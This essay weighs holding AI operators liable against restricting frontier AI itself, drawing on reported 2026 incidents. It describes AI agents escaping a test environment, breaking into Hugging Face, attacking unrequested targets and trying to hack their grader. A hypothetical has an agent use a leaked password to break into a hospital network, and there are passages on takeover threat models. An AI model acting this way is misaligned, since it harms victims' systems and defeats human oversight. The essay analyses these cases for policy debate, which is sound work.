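# Regulating the people who run AI or restraining the technology: the arguments and the legal tools

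## What the dispute is about

Lawmakers, regulators and researchers disagree about whom or what the law on artificial intelligence should restrict. Some see an AI system as a tool with no mind of its own, so they think the law should regulate the people and companies that build and run it. Others think the most capable systems are dangerous no matter how careful their operators are, so the law has to restrain the systems themselves by slowing their development, capping their power or banning some of them. Supporters of the two views clashed in autumn 2026, after AI systems had entered other people's computers without permission.

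In the best-known case, in July of that year, models that OpenAI was testing escaped a closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code. About 700 AI agents carried out the attack, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Anthropic and Meta also disclosed break-ins by their own models. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders's office gave these incidents as its reason for a bill to ban superintelligence, roughly AI that far exceeds human ability across most tasks. Sanders told the Associated Press in an interview that he worries about a system that "could act independently of human control" (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

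Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, drew nearly the opposite lesson. He said in Austin that he would resist talk of agents that "break loose" with "wills and desires of their own", according to The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*. He said the audit trails showed systems carrying out people's instructions, and that existing law could deal with those people.

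Congress had settled nothing by December. The heads of the largest AI companies had signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, mostly about auditors, and Democrats had won both houses in the November elections. Ali Swenson reported in the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that proposals ranged from mandatory incident reports to Sanders's ban, and that a new advocacy group was campaigning to halt all frontier development. In a September poll, 64% of Americans thought that AI was developing "too fast", a view that is about equally consistent with supporting a strict liability law or a ban.

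### Operators, agents and the frontier

An AI system usually involves several parties. The developer trains the model, the program at the system's core. The deployer puts the model into a product or a workflow, as an airline does when it adds a chatbot to its website. The user gives it a task. All of them are operators, which here means anyone who builds, deploys or runs an AI system. (Bills often use the word only for whoever runs the system.) One company can fill every role. OpenAI, for example, both built and ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face. In ordinary commerce, different parties fill these roles, and Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) adds two more, the vendor that packages the model as a product and the employee who puts it to use, sometimes without telling the legal department.

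An AI agent takes a goal, breaks it into steps and carries them out with software tools, whereas a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. An agent can log in to applications, run code and send email, and it may work for hours with nobody watching. It needs passwords and accounts to be useful, but it can also do damage with them. Closer human supervision only partly solves this problem. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a Senate subcommittee that in many cases agents act too fast and do too much for humans to supervise in detail, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*).

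Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) counts five to ten companies in the United States that can afford to make them, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Some people instead use the phrase for any model above a certain level of risk, a distinction Toner and Fist drew when they summarised a series of policy workshops in 2023. A statute based on the first definition stops covering a model once better ones overtake it, while a statute based on the second continues to cover it and in time applies to a great many systems far behind the best. Toner and Fist thought the first definition more workable.

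### What a rule attaches to, and when it applies

Regulating people and restraining technology are not literally alternatives, because any law about AI has to apply to a person or a company. As Dickinson Wright points out, nobody can sue an AI agent, fine it or put it in jail. A ban on training a model is therefore a duty on its developer. The proposed ban on superintelligence works the same way. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, states that "no person or entity may develop or deploy" such a system. An individual who tries would face up to 20 years in prison. A company would have to dissolve and stop doing business for good, a penalty the sponsors call the corporate death penalty.

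Rules for people also shape the technology. If a developer must pay for break-ins unless it has installed reasonable safeguards, it will build a somewhat different agent.

The two positions still differ in substance over what counts as a breach. Under the ban, a developer breaks the law by building the system, even if it never leaves a locked laboratory and hurts no one. Under a liability rule, the same developer owes nothing until somebody suffers harm. It therefore helps to ask what any proposed rule applies to, and at what point.

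Ball and Ramakrishnan sort rules by their trigger, the fact that makes a rule apply. A use-based rule depends on what someone does with AI. A model-based rule depends on a property of the model, usually its training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. An entity-based rule depends on a property of the company, such as its yearly spending on AI research. Toner and Fist discuss a fourth kind of rule, which covers the inputs to AI, meaning chips and the data centres that house them. Lawyers call a rule *ex ante* if it applies before any harm, like a licence or a ban, and *ex post* if it applies afterwards, like damages or punishment.

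| The rule attaches to | Example | Whom it binds | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A use | Texas HB 1709 (bill, 2025): written impact assessments for AI that affects access to services such as healthcare | Developers, distributors and larger business users | Before harm |
| A use | AI Agent Accountability Act (bill, 2026): liability for hacking by AI agents | Those who run the agent, and its developer | Mainly after harm |
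| A company | Duties for any firm that spends over $1 billion a year on advanced AI research (proposal, 2025) | The firm | Before harm |
| A model | AI Kill Switch Act (bill, 2026): the ability to shut a model down at once | The developer | Before harm |
| An input | Export controls on AI chips | Chip makers and sellers | Before harm |

Actual bills don't fit these categories neatly. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a later amendment added a minimum of $100 million in computing costs. The bill would have required developers of these models to give the state a safety plan in advance, and allowed the attorney general to seek damages afterward if carelessness led to disaster.

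The trigger for a law's duties also does not have to determine what those duties are. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that a statute could impose duties on a company because one of its models has a certain property, and those duties could cover everything risky the company does.

People who favour *ex post* rules also hope these will change how companies behave before any harm occurs. Senator Josh Hawley predicted that AI companies would "pay a little bit more attention" to training once they knew they were liable, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

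### One break-in under each kind of rule

Suppose a medical billing firm tells an AI agent to match 400 unpaid invoices against a hospital's records by morning. The hospital's portal rejects the agent's login. The agent finds a password that a contractor left in some public code, uses it to get in, and works its way through the network to the patient database. Its queries overload a server that the emergency room depends on, and ambulances have to go elsewhere for six hours. One company trained the model, a vendor turned it into an agent, the billing firm deployed it, and a clerk typed the task. None of them asked for a break-in or ruled one out.

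The earliest rules apply when the developer acquires its computing power, perhaps a year before. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how some members of Congress want to tighten export controls through the year-end defence bill. Those controls would bind the chip seller, and would matter here only if the chips were going abroad. Toner and Fist mention a lighter duty for domestic data centres, under which very large customers state what they plan to do with the computing power. The developer would have stated, truthfully, that it was training a general-purpose assistant. Of all the rules on inputs, only a hard cap could have protected the emergency room, by leaving the developer unable to train the model at all, but this would also have prevented every harmless use of the model.

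A company-based rule would have covered the developer if it had spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous calendar year. The developer would then have had to meet whatever duties the statute set, such as having sound procedures for testing its models, whether the billing agent ran on its largest model or on a small, cheap one. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave the list of duties open, so we cannot tell from their trigger alone whether anyone would have tested for break-ins. The rule would not have applied if a much smaller firm had trained the model.

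The model-based rules apply at the next stage, training and release. SB 1047 would have required the developer to file its plan for testing the model and limiting its dangers. But the bill covered "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, and six hours of diverted ambulances might well fall short of that. The Sanders bill fits the case better. Under it, the developer of an advanced system would have needed federal approval before deployment, even if the model were nowhere near superintelligence. The new agency would also have supervised the removal of dangerous capabilities, including the capacity for unauthorised cyberattacks.

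A kill-switch mandate would require the developer to build a shutdown mechanism in advance, which might help on the night of the attack. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed the mandate within days of OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). The switch would have let the developer stop the model at once, but only if a person or monitoring system had noticed what was happening inside a hospital the developer had never heard of.

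A use-based rule like HB 1709 might have required paperwork from the developer, the vendor and the billing firm before the firm switched the agent on. The Texas bill applied a form of civil rights law to decisions with a material effect on access to services, and it defined "decision" so broadly that invoice matching could conceivably have qualified. The resulting assessment would have covered whether the agent treated patients unfairly, but probably not stolen passwords.

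The dispute is about who should pay and who should be punished after the ambulances are diverted. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids intentional access to a computer without authorisation, and it lets a victim with at least $5,000 in losses sue. Intent is hard to show here because the billing firm did not know that its agent had accessed the hospital's computers. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan thinks that consumer protection law covers what autonomous agents do, but that criminal hacking law may not.

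Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to close that gap, and a crashed emergency room was one of Hawley's own examples. Under the bill, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the billing firm would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused the damage. The developer would be civilly and criminally liable if it knew or had reason to know that the agent could hack and failed to install reasonable safeguards. The CLAIM Act, a discussion draft from Representative Lori Trahan, would make the developer liable for an AI system's harmful conduct wherever the same conduct would be unlawful for a person, according to The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026).

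Much of the dispute depends on whether the developer knew, or could have found out, that its model would break into a hospital to finish an invoice job. A federal reviewer would need to know this before release, while a jury under the Hawley–Murphy bill would consider it afterwards, knowing what had happened.

### Three positions

People who see AI as a tool want the law to identify the operator at fault and hold them responsible for the harm. They differ on how much new law this takes. Ferguson would mostly use existing law, whereas Hawley, who says agents are "a product", wants new liability and longer criminal penalties. Advocates of restraint, including Sanders, want limits on which systems anyone may build, in force before the systems exist. Ball and Ramakrishnan take a position between these. They want the law to regulate frontier developers as companies, somewhat as it regulates banks,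 and to cover everything risky that a developer does.

The positions differ on whether it matters if an AI has a mind. Ferguson objects to language that gives agents wills of their own, though a system without a will might still be beyond its developer's control. The positions also differ on what happened in 2026 and whether the agents did what people had told them to do. Relying mainly on law after the fact works only if the prospect of paying makes developers careful beforehand, even about harms too large for any company to pay for, and if statutes against human hackers cover break-ins that no human intended. The other two positions require legislators to write sensible duties for a technology that changes every few months, and a ban also requires them to define the forbidden system before anyone has built one.

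## The case for treating AI as a tool and binding the people who run it

At the Austin event on 25 September 2026, someone noted that OpenAI had told Australia one of its agents had hacked a government health portal, and asked Andrew Ferguson how the FTC would apply its existing legal tools. Ferguson first objected that "agentic" could be a useful word for a new kind of tool but didn't mean the tool had done anything on its own. He described a joke from social media in which a man tells his computer to hack a website, the computer reports that it has, and the man is horrified. Townhall's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026) also quotes his conclusion: "The man who wielded the hammer ought to suffer the consequences of his conduct."

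The hammer comparison rests on the claim that AI systems don't have minds. People who agree with Ferguson about whom to blame often have other reasons. Some think that talk of rogue machines gives companies an excuse. Others point out that the same model can do both good and harm, and conclude that the law should target the harm.

### A system without a will

Laws change what people do mainly by threatening something they value. A contractor who might lose her job over a leaked password takes more care with passwords. An AI model has no job, savings or liberty to lose, and on this view it doesn't want anything, so a legal duty placed on the model would have no effect. (A developer can train a model to follow the law, but then the developer is the one responding to the law.) Every AI system also has people behind it who chose to train it, connected it to a network or left it running overnight.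 Those people respond to the threat of fines and prison, so the duty should fall on them.

In *The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data* (2017), Yale law professor Jack Balkin called the opposite view the homunculus fallacy, the belief that a little person inside the program has good or bad intentions and makes the program act on them. Balkin wanted laws for the people and companies that use robots and algorithms, unlike Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which robots themselves must follow.

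Suppose a lender's algorithm turns down nearly everyone from one neighbourhood. Asking who chose the data and who saves money on the refusals can identify somebody a court can hold responsible, which asking whether the algorithm is prejudiced cannot. Balkin thought that such a company owed its customers duties of loyalty and care, similar to those of a doctor or lawyer. He also thought it had a duty not to make the public bear the harm its algorithms cause, much as a factory shouldn't pollute its neighbours' air.

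The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010) that people own robots and determine their goals, so they can't pass moral or legal responsibility on to them. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant objected in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017) that manufacturers could use such a status to shift their liability onto a machine. An accident victim might then win in court against a machine that had no money to pay damages and couldn't be deterred by losing.

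Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, reached a similar conclusion by thinking about trust. People trust a friend because they know the friend's character, but they trust an airline because laws and inspectors constrain it. In *AI and Trust* (2023), he predicted that people would confuse these two kinds of trust, because a chatbot can talk like a friend although it is a service that a company runs for its own purposes. He thought lawmakers made the same mistake when they wrote rules for AI systems and overlooked the corporations that control them. He argued that some human is always responsible for what an AI does, though he allowed that this might change.

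The deterrence argument would hold even if AI were no longer just a tool. A machine with a will of its own would still make a poor defendant if it had no property to seize and no body to lock up. The argument is therefore a good reason not to make AI systems legal persons, but it is a weaker objection to Sanders's ban, which also binds only people and companies.

### "Rogue AI" as an excuse

Zweifel-Keegan reports that Ferguson described the language he dislikes as an attempt to shield companies from liability for outcomes they had caused.

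Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who has followed AI for more than 40 years, makes a related complaint about how people described the attack on Hugging Face. In her view, "the blame lies with the humans who failed at engineering safe testing conditions." She objects to accounts in which a company loses control of rogue agents that escape from their cages and form a scheming, colluding swarm. Her explanation shifts attention from how to contain agents better to who designed the test and who approved it.

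The columnist Michael Hiltzik, who quotes her in the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), applies the point to several cases. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, he writes, because OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards to see what would happen, and in other cases managers seem to have left their systems unattended. (What the agents had been told to do is disputed.) He also gives an example without rogue agents. At the start of the Iran war, the United States bombed a primary school and killed as many as 180 people. By Hiltzik's account, the military had relied on AI to identify the school as a target. The admiral in charge of the region has said that humans always make the final decision on what to shoot. Taking him at his word, Hiltzik argues that humans decided to bomb the school and got the decision wrong with AI's help.

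Hiltzik extends the point to human extinction. In a 2025 study, Michael Vermeer and colleagues at the research organisation RAND examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate as possible routes to it. They couldn't rule extinction out, but they found that anyone attempting it would have to overcome significant constraints, and Hiltzik stresses that all three routes require human action. However, the study came out before the break-ins of the following summer, so we can't learn much from it about what they revealed.

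In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the economist Dan Davies uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement in which an organisation hands a decision to a rule or a system, so that there is no decision-maker to blame when things go wrong. In one of his cases, airline staff at Schiphol airport in 1999 put 440 live squirrels through a shredder because the animals had arrived without the right papers. The staff were following a policy, and whoever wrote it hadn't considered such a case.

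The Contrarian, a political news site, calls superintelligent AI, which nobody has built yet, "the ultimate accountability sink". The site argues that the more people discuss what a future system might decide to do, the less they discuss what its makers are choosing to do now. It says that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI should have had to admit that it had made a weapon and committed a crime with it. According to the site, OpenAI instead presented the weapon as a mysterious creature it had discovered, and the discovery became a reason to give the company more resources.

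Writers on technology policy have made similar complaints about the wider debate. In *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’*, Salvaggio (2026) objects to the industry's habit of reading intentions into whatever a model does. He criticizes, among others, Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher who thinks the models attacked Hugging Face as part of a strategy to learn how they would be graded. In *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, Sinha (2026) argues that the panic about rogue minds and the utopian sales talk rely on the same broken metaphors, which misdirect public concern.

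Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham, notes that many people treat OpenAI's repeated claims that it didn't intend the break-ins as if they settled the matter. "That's what people who don't want to be held responsible often say", she says in the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI*. Police and prosecutors hear such claims all the time and carry on investigating.

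OpenAI may benefit from saying that it lost control of its agents, but the claim could still be true. Not everyone who gives the warning profits from it, since Coxon reportedly gave up his equity in Anthropic when he left.

I think the argument works better as a claim about what losing control should mean legally. When a tiger escapes from a zoo, people ask about the lock, even if they accept that the tiger wanted to leave. Similarly, "our agents got away from us" could be true and still count against the company that says it.

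### The same model helps and harms

Before he chaired the FTC, Ferguson worked out a different argument in a case about fake reviews. Rytr sold a writing assistant with more than 40 functions, including ones for job descriptions, poems and song lyrics. One function drafted customer reviews, and subscribers paying $29 a month could generate an unlimited number. In September 2024 the FTC accused Rytr of giving its users the means to deceive shoppers. Rytr settled by promising not to offer the function again.

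Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, complained that the agency hadn't identified a single published review written with Rytr, let alone a false one. Many people find reviews hard to write and could use the tool to draft honest ones. He argued that if it were illegal to sell something a liar could use, the makers of pencils, printers and billboards would be breaking the law too. He compared Rytr's tool to Sony's Betamax video recorder, which people could use to copy television programmes illegally on a huge scale. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that Sony hadn't violated copyright law by selling the recorder, because it also had substantial lawful uses.

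Ferguson did accept that the law can forbid a product that has no reasonable use except cheating people, such as the punch boards that manufacturers once made for illegal lotteries. He also accepted that it can hold the seller of an ordinary product liable if the seller knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer will use it to break the law. In December 2025 the FTC adopted his view of the case and voted two to none to set the order aside. The law firm Parker Poe (2025) reports that the commissioners also objected that the order had barred a whole category of AI function that had legitimate uses.

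Ferguson's test is whether the seller had reason to know what a customer would do. The Hawley–Murphy bill uses nearly the same words about knowledge, but applies them to what the agent could do. A developer that has tested its model for hacking ability will often know what the agent could do but have no idea what a customer would do, so it could be safe under Ferguson's test and liable under the bill.

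Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the general-purpose argument most fully in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet. They argue that it may transform society, but over decades and through people's decisions about how to use it, and that people can stay in control of it.

Narayanan and Kapoor use phishing, the practice of stealing passwords with fake emails, to show why model developers are badly placed to prevent misuse. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether a marketing department or a thief will send it. The harm depends on who sends the email, who receives it and where the link goes. An email provider can see much of that, while the model receives only the request. They conclude that most defences against misuse belong downstream of the model, for example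 in email filters and web browsers.

Narayanan and Kapoor call the rival strategy nonproliferation, after the policy of keeping nuclear weapons in few hands. For AI, this means measures such as licences and export controls that limit who can build or obtain powerful models. They think the strategy is brittle because a single leak, or a single rival that trains an equivalent model, undoes it, and falling costs make that more likely each year. They also argue that it leaves society dependent on a few companies, so a flaw in one company's model could affect many people at once.

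Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means preparing society to limit harm and recover from it, whatever its source. Their proposals include incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, stronger cybersecurity and AI tools for defenders. In the hospital example, a resilient portal would have required more than the contractor's password, and the patient database couldn't have taken down a server that the emergency room needed. Those precautions would have stopped a human intruder as well. They would also constrain the agent with ordinary security engineering, by giving it only the access its task requires, monitoring it and building in ways to stop it.

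The strength of their case against nonproliferation depends on how quickly the ability to build these models spreads. Ferguson said in August 2026 that the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). But frontier models still cost too much for all but the few American companies that Ball and Ramakrishnan counted. And even an imperfect restriction might be worth having if it gave hospitals an extra year to fix their portals.

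The comparison with pencils also has a weakness. Rytr's tool, like a pencil, could do harm only if a dishonest person used it. The attack on Hugging Face involved no dishonest customer, only OpenAI and its own agents. Ferguson can reply that somebody still told the agents what to do, but then his case depends on what the instructions were.

Narayanan and Kapoor later wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and others who expect far faster progress. In it, the two accept that "strong AGI", meaning roughly AI that can do everything people can do with their minds, would not be a normal technology if someone built and deployed it in the near future. They don't expect that to happen so soon, so a good part of their disagreement with people who want a ban is about timing.

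### Existing law or new law

Ferguson relies on existing law for now because he thinks regulators should wait. He told lawmakers, "We see how things go and then we address problems as they arise" (The Record, *FTC’s Ferguson tells lawmakers agency won’t regulate AI until after problems occur*). He argues that AI changes faster than its own engineers can predict, so a regulator who steps in early will probably get it wrong. He also doesn't want the FTC to regulate AI in general. Koenig (2026) reports in *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'* that he told Congress in April the agency would use its existing authority against AI-facilitated fraud and deceptive claims about AI.

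Ferguson leaves room for new powers if consumer protection and product liability turn out to be too weak. But he warns that lawmakers shouldn't listen only to the established companies about how to regulate them, Zweifel-Keegan reports. Some of those companies have asked for safety regulation while also seeking exemptions from antitrust law, so that they can agree with each other to limit development. Ferguson doubts their sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

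His record on online advertising suggests what might change his mind. The FTC has been investigating fraudulent ads, and The Straits Times reports that those investigations convinced him that online platforms needed a general rule. He now wants the rules to be "hyper-clear". The agency has also opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, which could convince him that agents need a general rule too. The drawback is that other people get hurt while the agency learns.

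Even without a new statute, Ferguson's approach would demand a lot from companies. If investigators use audit trails to decide who was responsible, a company needs trails that they will believe. Zweifel-Keegan expects businesses to need permanent logs of who authorised each task, what permissions the agent had and what limits the company enforced.

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, also tells policymakers to start with existing laws, including product liability and tort law. She says AI executives talk as if they operated in a legal vacuum. Yet the FTC brought the Rytr case while she was in charge. So an agency can be applying existing law whether it acts against a tool because customers might use it to lie or waits until one of them does.

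Like Khan, Hiltzik would start by enforcing current law. He distrusts the industry's requests for regulation because the industry tends to design the regulation. He points out that the White House accord doesn't mention government oversight. OpenAI's blueprint would put a federal standards centre in charge, and the centre's parent agency runs a consortium that includes virtually every AI company.

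Hiltzik also observes that regulation nearly always arrives late. Doctors recognised black lung in coal miners in the mid-19th century, but federal oversight of coal dust didn't begin until 1969. I think this history counts against waiting. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that a similar delay with AI might mean regulators act too late to do any good. Hiltzik mainly answers that the industry's proposals aren't real regulation. He may be right about the proposals, but that doesn't address the problem of delay.

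*It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* (Raus, 2026) proposes enforcing existing laws against fraud, hacking and theft, and adding narrow rules where those laws fall short. It also proposes helping businesses get the latest tools for defending themselves, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by resilience.

Others who accept the premise want considerably more. Schneier called for laws on when companies must disclose that they are using AI and how they trained it, for safety rules on when AI may affect the physical world, and for penalties large enough to make companies behave. Balkin's duty of loyalty to users would also add substantially to ordinary sales and contract law.

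Homeland Security News Wire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, by a legal scholar, proposes building the law around the interests that AI can threaten, such as privacy, equality, safety and people's control over their own choices. Lawmakers have tended to regulate one technology at a time. For example, the Take It Down Act of 2025 deals with intimate images shared without consent, including AI-generated ones. A law built around harms to these broader interests could cover both an AI agent that breaks into a network and a chatbot that encourages a lonely teenager to depend on it. The article mentions a 14-year-old boy who used a role-playing chatbot heavily and died by suicide. Google and the chatbot's maker, Character.ai, agreed to settle his mother's lawsuit in January 2026.

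Mosregtoday's *ИИ — не человек* ("AI is not a human being") summarises an article in The Hill by Sheldon Jacobson, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, and Daniel Solow, a professor at Case Western Reserve University. Like Ferguson, they think it is a mistake to treat AI as a being with intentions and moral responsibility, and they worry that clumsy restrictions would hold back medicine and drug development. They want regulators to look at what a system can do, which data and tools it can reach, how autonomously it acts, where it is vulnerable and who is responsible for launching it. Only the last of these is about a person. To assess the others, a regulator would have to examine the system itself and might decide to restrict it, even while treating AI as a tool.

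## The case for holding back the technology itself

Jacobson and Solow would have a regulator examine each system and then decide whether to restrict it. Advocates of restraint doubt that anyone can examine a very capable system well enough, so they want the law to limit which systems companies may build at all. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers cannot reliably control what very capable AI systems will do.
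2. The worst harm from such systems could be irreversible, so punishing someone afterwards comes too late.
3. Competition stops any single company from waiting until it can control them.
4. Therefore, public authority must limit the building of such systems.

People who accept all four steps still disagree about how much the last one requires. Some want to stop frontier development everywhere, while others would settle for a wait of two or three months before developers use a new model to help build the next one.

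### Control, irreversible harm and competition

Engineers write ordinary software line by line, but they produce an AI model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well on training tasks. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, describe the result as grown rather than crafted. A developer can read every number and still be unable to predict what the model will do in an unfamiliar situation. Developers run tests for this reason, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that no test can safely recreate the most important case, in which a system is strong enough to overpower its makers, so the makers' methods have to work the first time.

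Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues in the Persuasion article *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that AI is gaining capabilities much faster than researchers are learning to understand and control it. He calls superintelligence the ultimate principal-agent problem, economists' term for the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to do what you want.

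Some of the best-known evidence comes from *We Must Pace the Frontier* by Amodei (2026), who opposes a ban. He writes that the agents in the Hugging Face attack went after targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He worries that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also writes that similar but milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, in response to those who blame one careless company.

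Amodei accepts only a weak version of the first premise, though. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he says the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, look inside it and hold it back when something seems wrong. He thinks they can build AI safely if they have enough time. Yudkowsky and Soares think present methods will fail however careful the developer is.

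People could eventually clean up a botnet, though it would be expensive, but they could not recover from extinction, and perhaps not from a permanent loss of control. The New Republic's *Someone Should Maybe Do Something About the AI Apocalypse, Right?* reports that Jacob Coxon wrote when he resigned from Anthropic that AI developers sincerely think the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that his colleague Evan Hubinger confirmed this. Hubinger puts the chance above 10% within ten years. Miotti adds that swarms of such systems could overpower governments, and a government that has lost power can't collect damages or jail anyone. The threat of punishment might still make developers careful beforehand. Amodei wants to keep that threat but denies that liability alone can ensure safety.

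*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July, says that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories worry most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems with little human involvement, because it could speed up progress until nobody understands or controls the results.

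To illustrate this pressure, suppose that five companies are racing and that there is a 10% chance of disaster if they all continue. If one stops, the chance might fall to 9.5%. That company would lose its customers and investors and still face nearly the whole danger. If all five stopped, the danger would almost disappear. Each company might therefore prefer that all of them stop, but keep racing anyway. This explains how Amodei could sign the statement while his company competed for the lead.

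Anthropic has postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* ("Amodei asks for laws to slow frontier AI"). So competition doesn't rule out all delay, and the third premise is plausible only if it refers to delays long enough to matter. Amodei says self-regulation isn't sufficient, because one company that ignored the rules could endanger the public, and he wants binding rules like those for aircraft and medicines. He also concedes that some useful forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" without government support.

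Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion needs one more assumption, that the limits would prevent more harm than they cause.

### No conscious machine required

Miotti says that superintelligent systems would be agents able to pursue their own objectives, rather than tools. The argument requires only that a system be good at finding actions that lead to some result, and that the result or the actions not be what people wanted. It does not depend on the system having "wills and desires", the kind of talk Ferguson rejects, although it can sound as if it does. A chess program, for example, will take an opponent's queen even though it has no feelings about winning.

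In the hospital example, the billing agent used the contractor's password because it was a way to match the invoices, and it would have done so whether or not it experienced anything. The claim about irreversible harm concerns the size of the damage, and the claim about competition concerns companies, so neither depends on whether the AI experiences anything. In his comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, OpenAI researcher Leo Gao compares self-improving AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, a process that has no mind.

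Balkin's warning about the homunculus therefore misses the argument, although it may well apply to some of the language that campaigners use.

### From a worldwide halt to a slower pace

Yudkowsky and Soares want every country to stop work on more capable AI, with international monitors tracking advanced chips. They would restrict much more than superintelligence itself because they think nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce it. In 2023, Yudkowsky declined to sign an open letter proposing a six-month pause because he thought the proposal was too weak.

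In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti proposes a narrower ban. He says he does not object to AI in general, which he considers vital for defence, science and the economy, but he wants national bans on superintelligence and an international agreement to extend them to everyone. Alex Sobel, a British MP, introduced a bill along these lines on 8 September 2026. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments not to wait for "another warning shot".

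The *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, asks for a prohibition that governments could lift only after there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably. By contrast, Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes the Sanders–Casar bill as a permanent ban. The statement's signatories included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser.

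Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, both signed the *Statement*. *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), which they wrote with many colleagues, asked governments to be ready to license the most powerful systems and to halt development if worrying capabilities appeared. In his Nobel banquet speech that December, Hinton said that nobody knows whether people can stay in control of digital beings more intelligent than themselves, and he called for urgent research on how to prevent such beings from wanting to take control.

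In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world but have no goals of its own, and that could also act as a check on AI agents. This is much like the tool that Ferguson thinks already exists. Bengio thinks companies are building something else, and that scientists still have to work out how to make the safe version.

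*Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that would let the world slow automated AI development if it had to, but it doesn't ask anyone to stop. The signatories agree only to a limited extent, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, would like the companies to start designing the mechanisms themselves. OpenAI replied that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future", according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

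By September, Amodei thought that time had come. He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wanted companies to begin voluntarily because laws take time to pass. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Studying them then, he says, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, so he thinks an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

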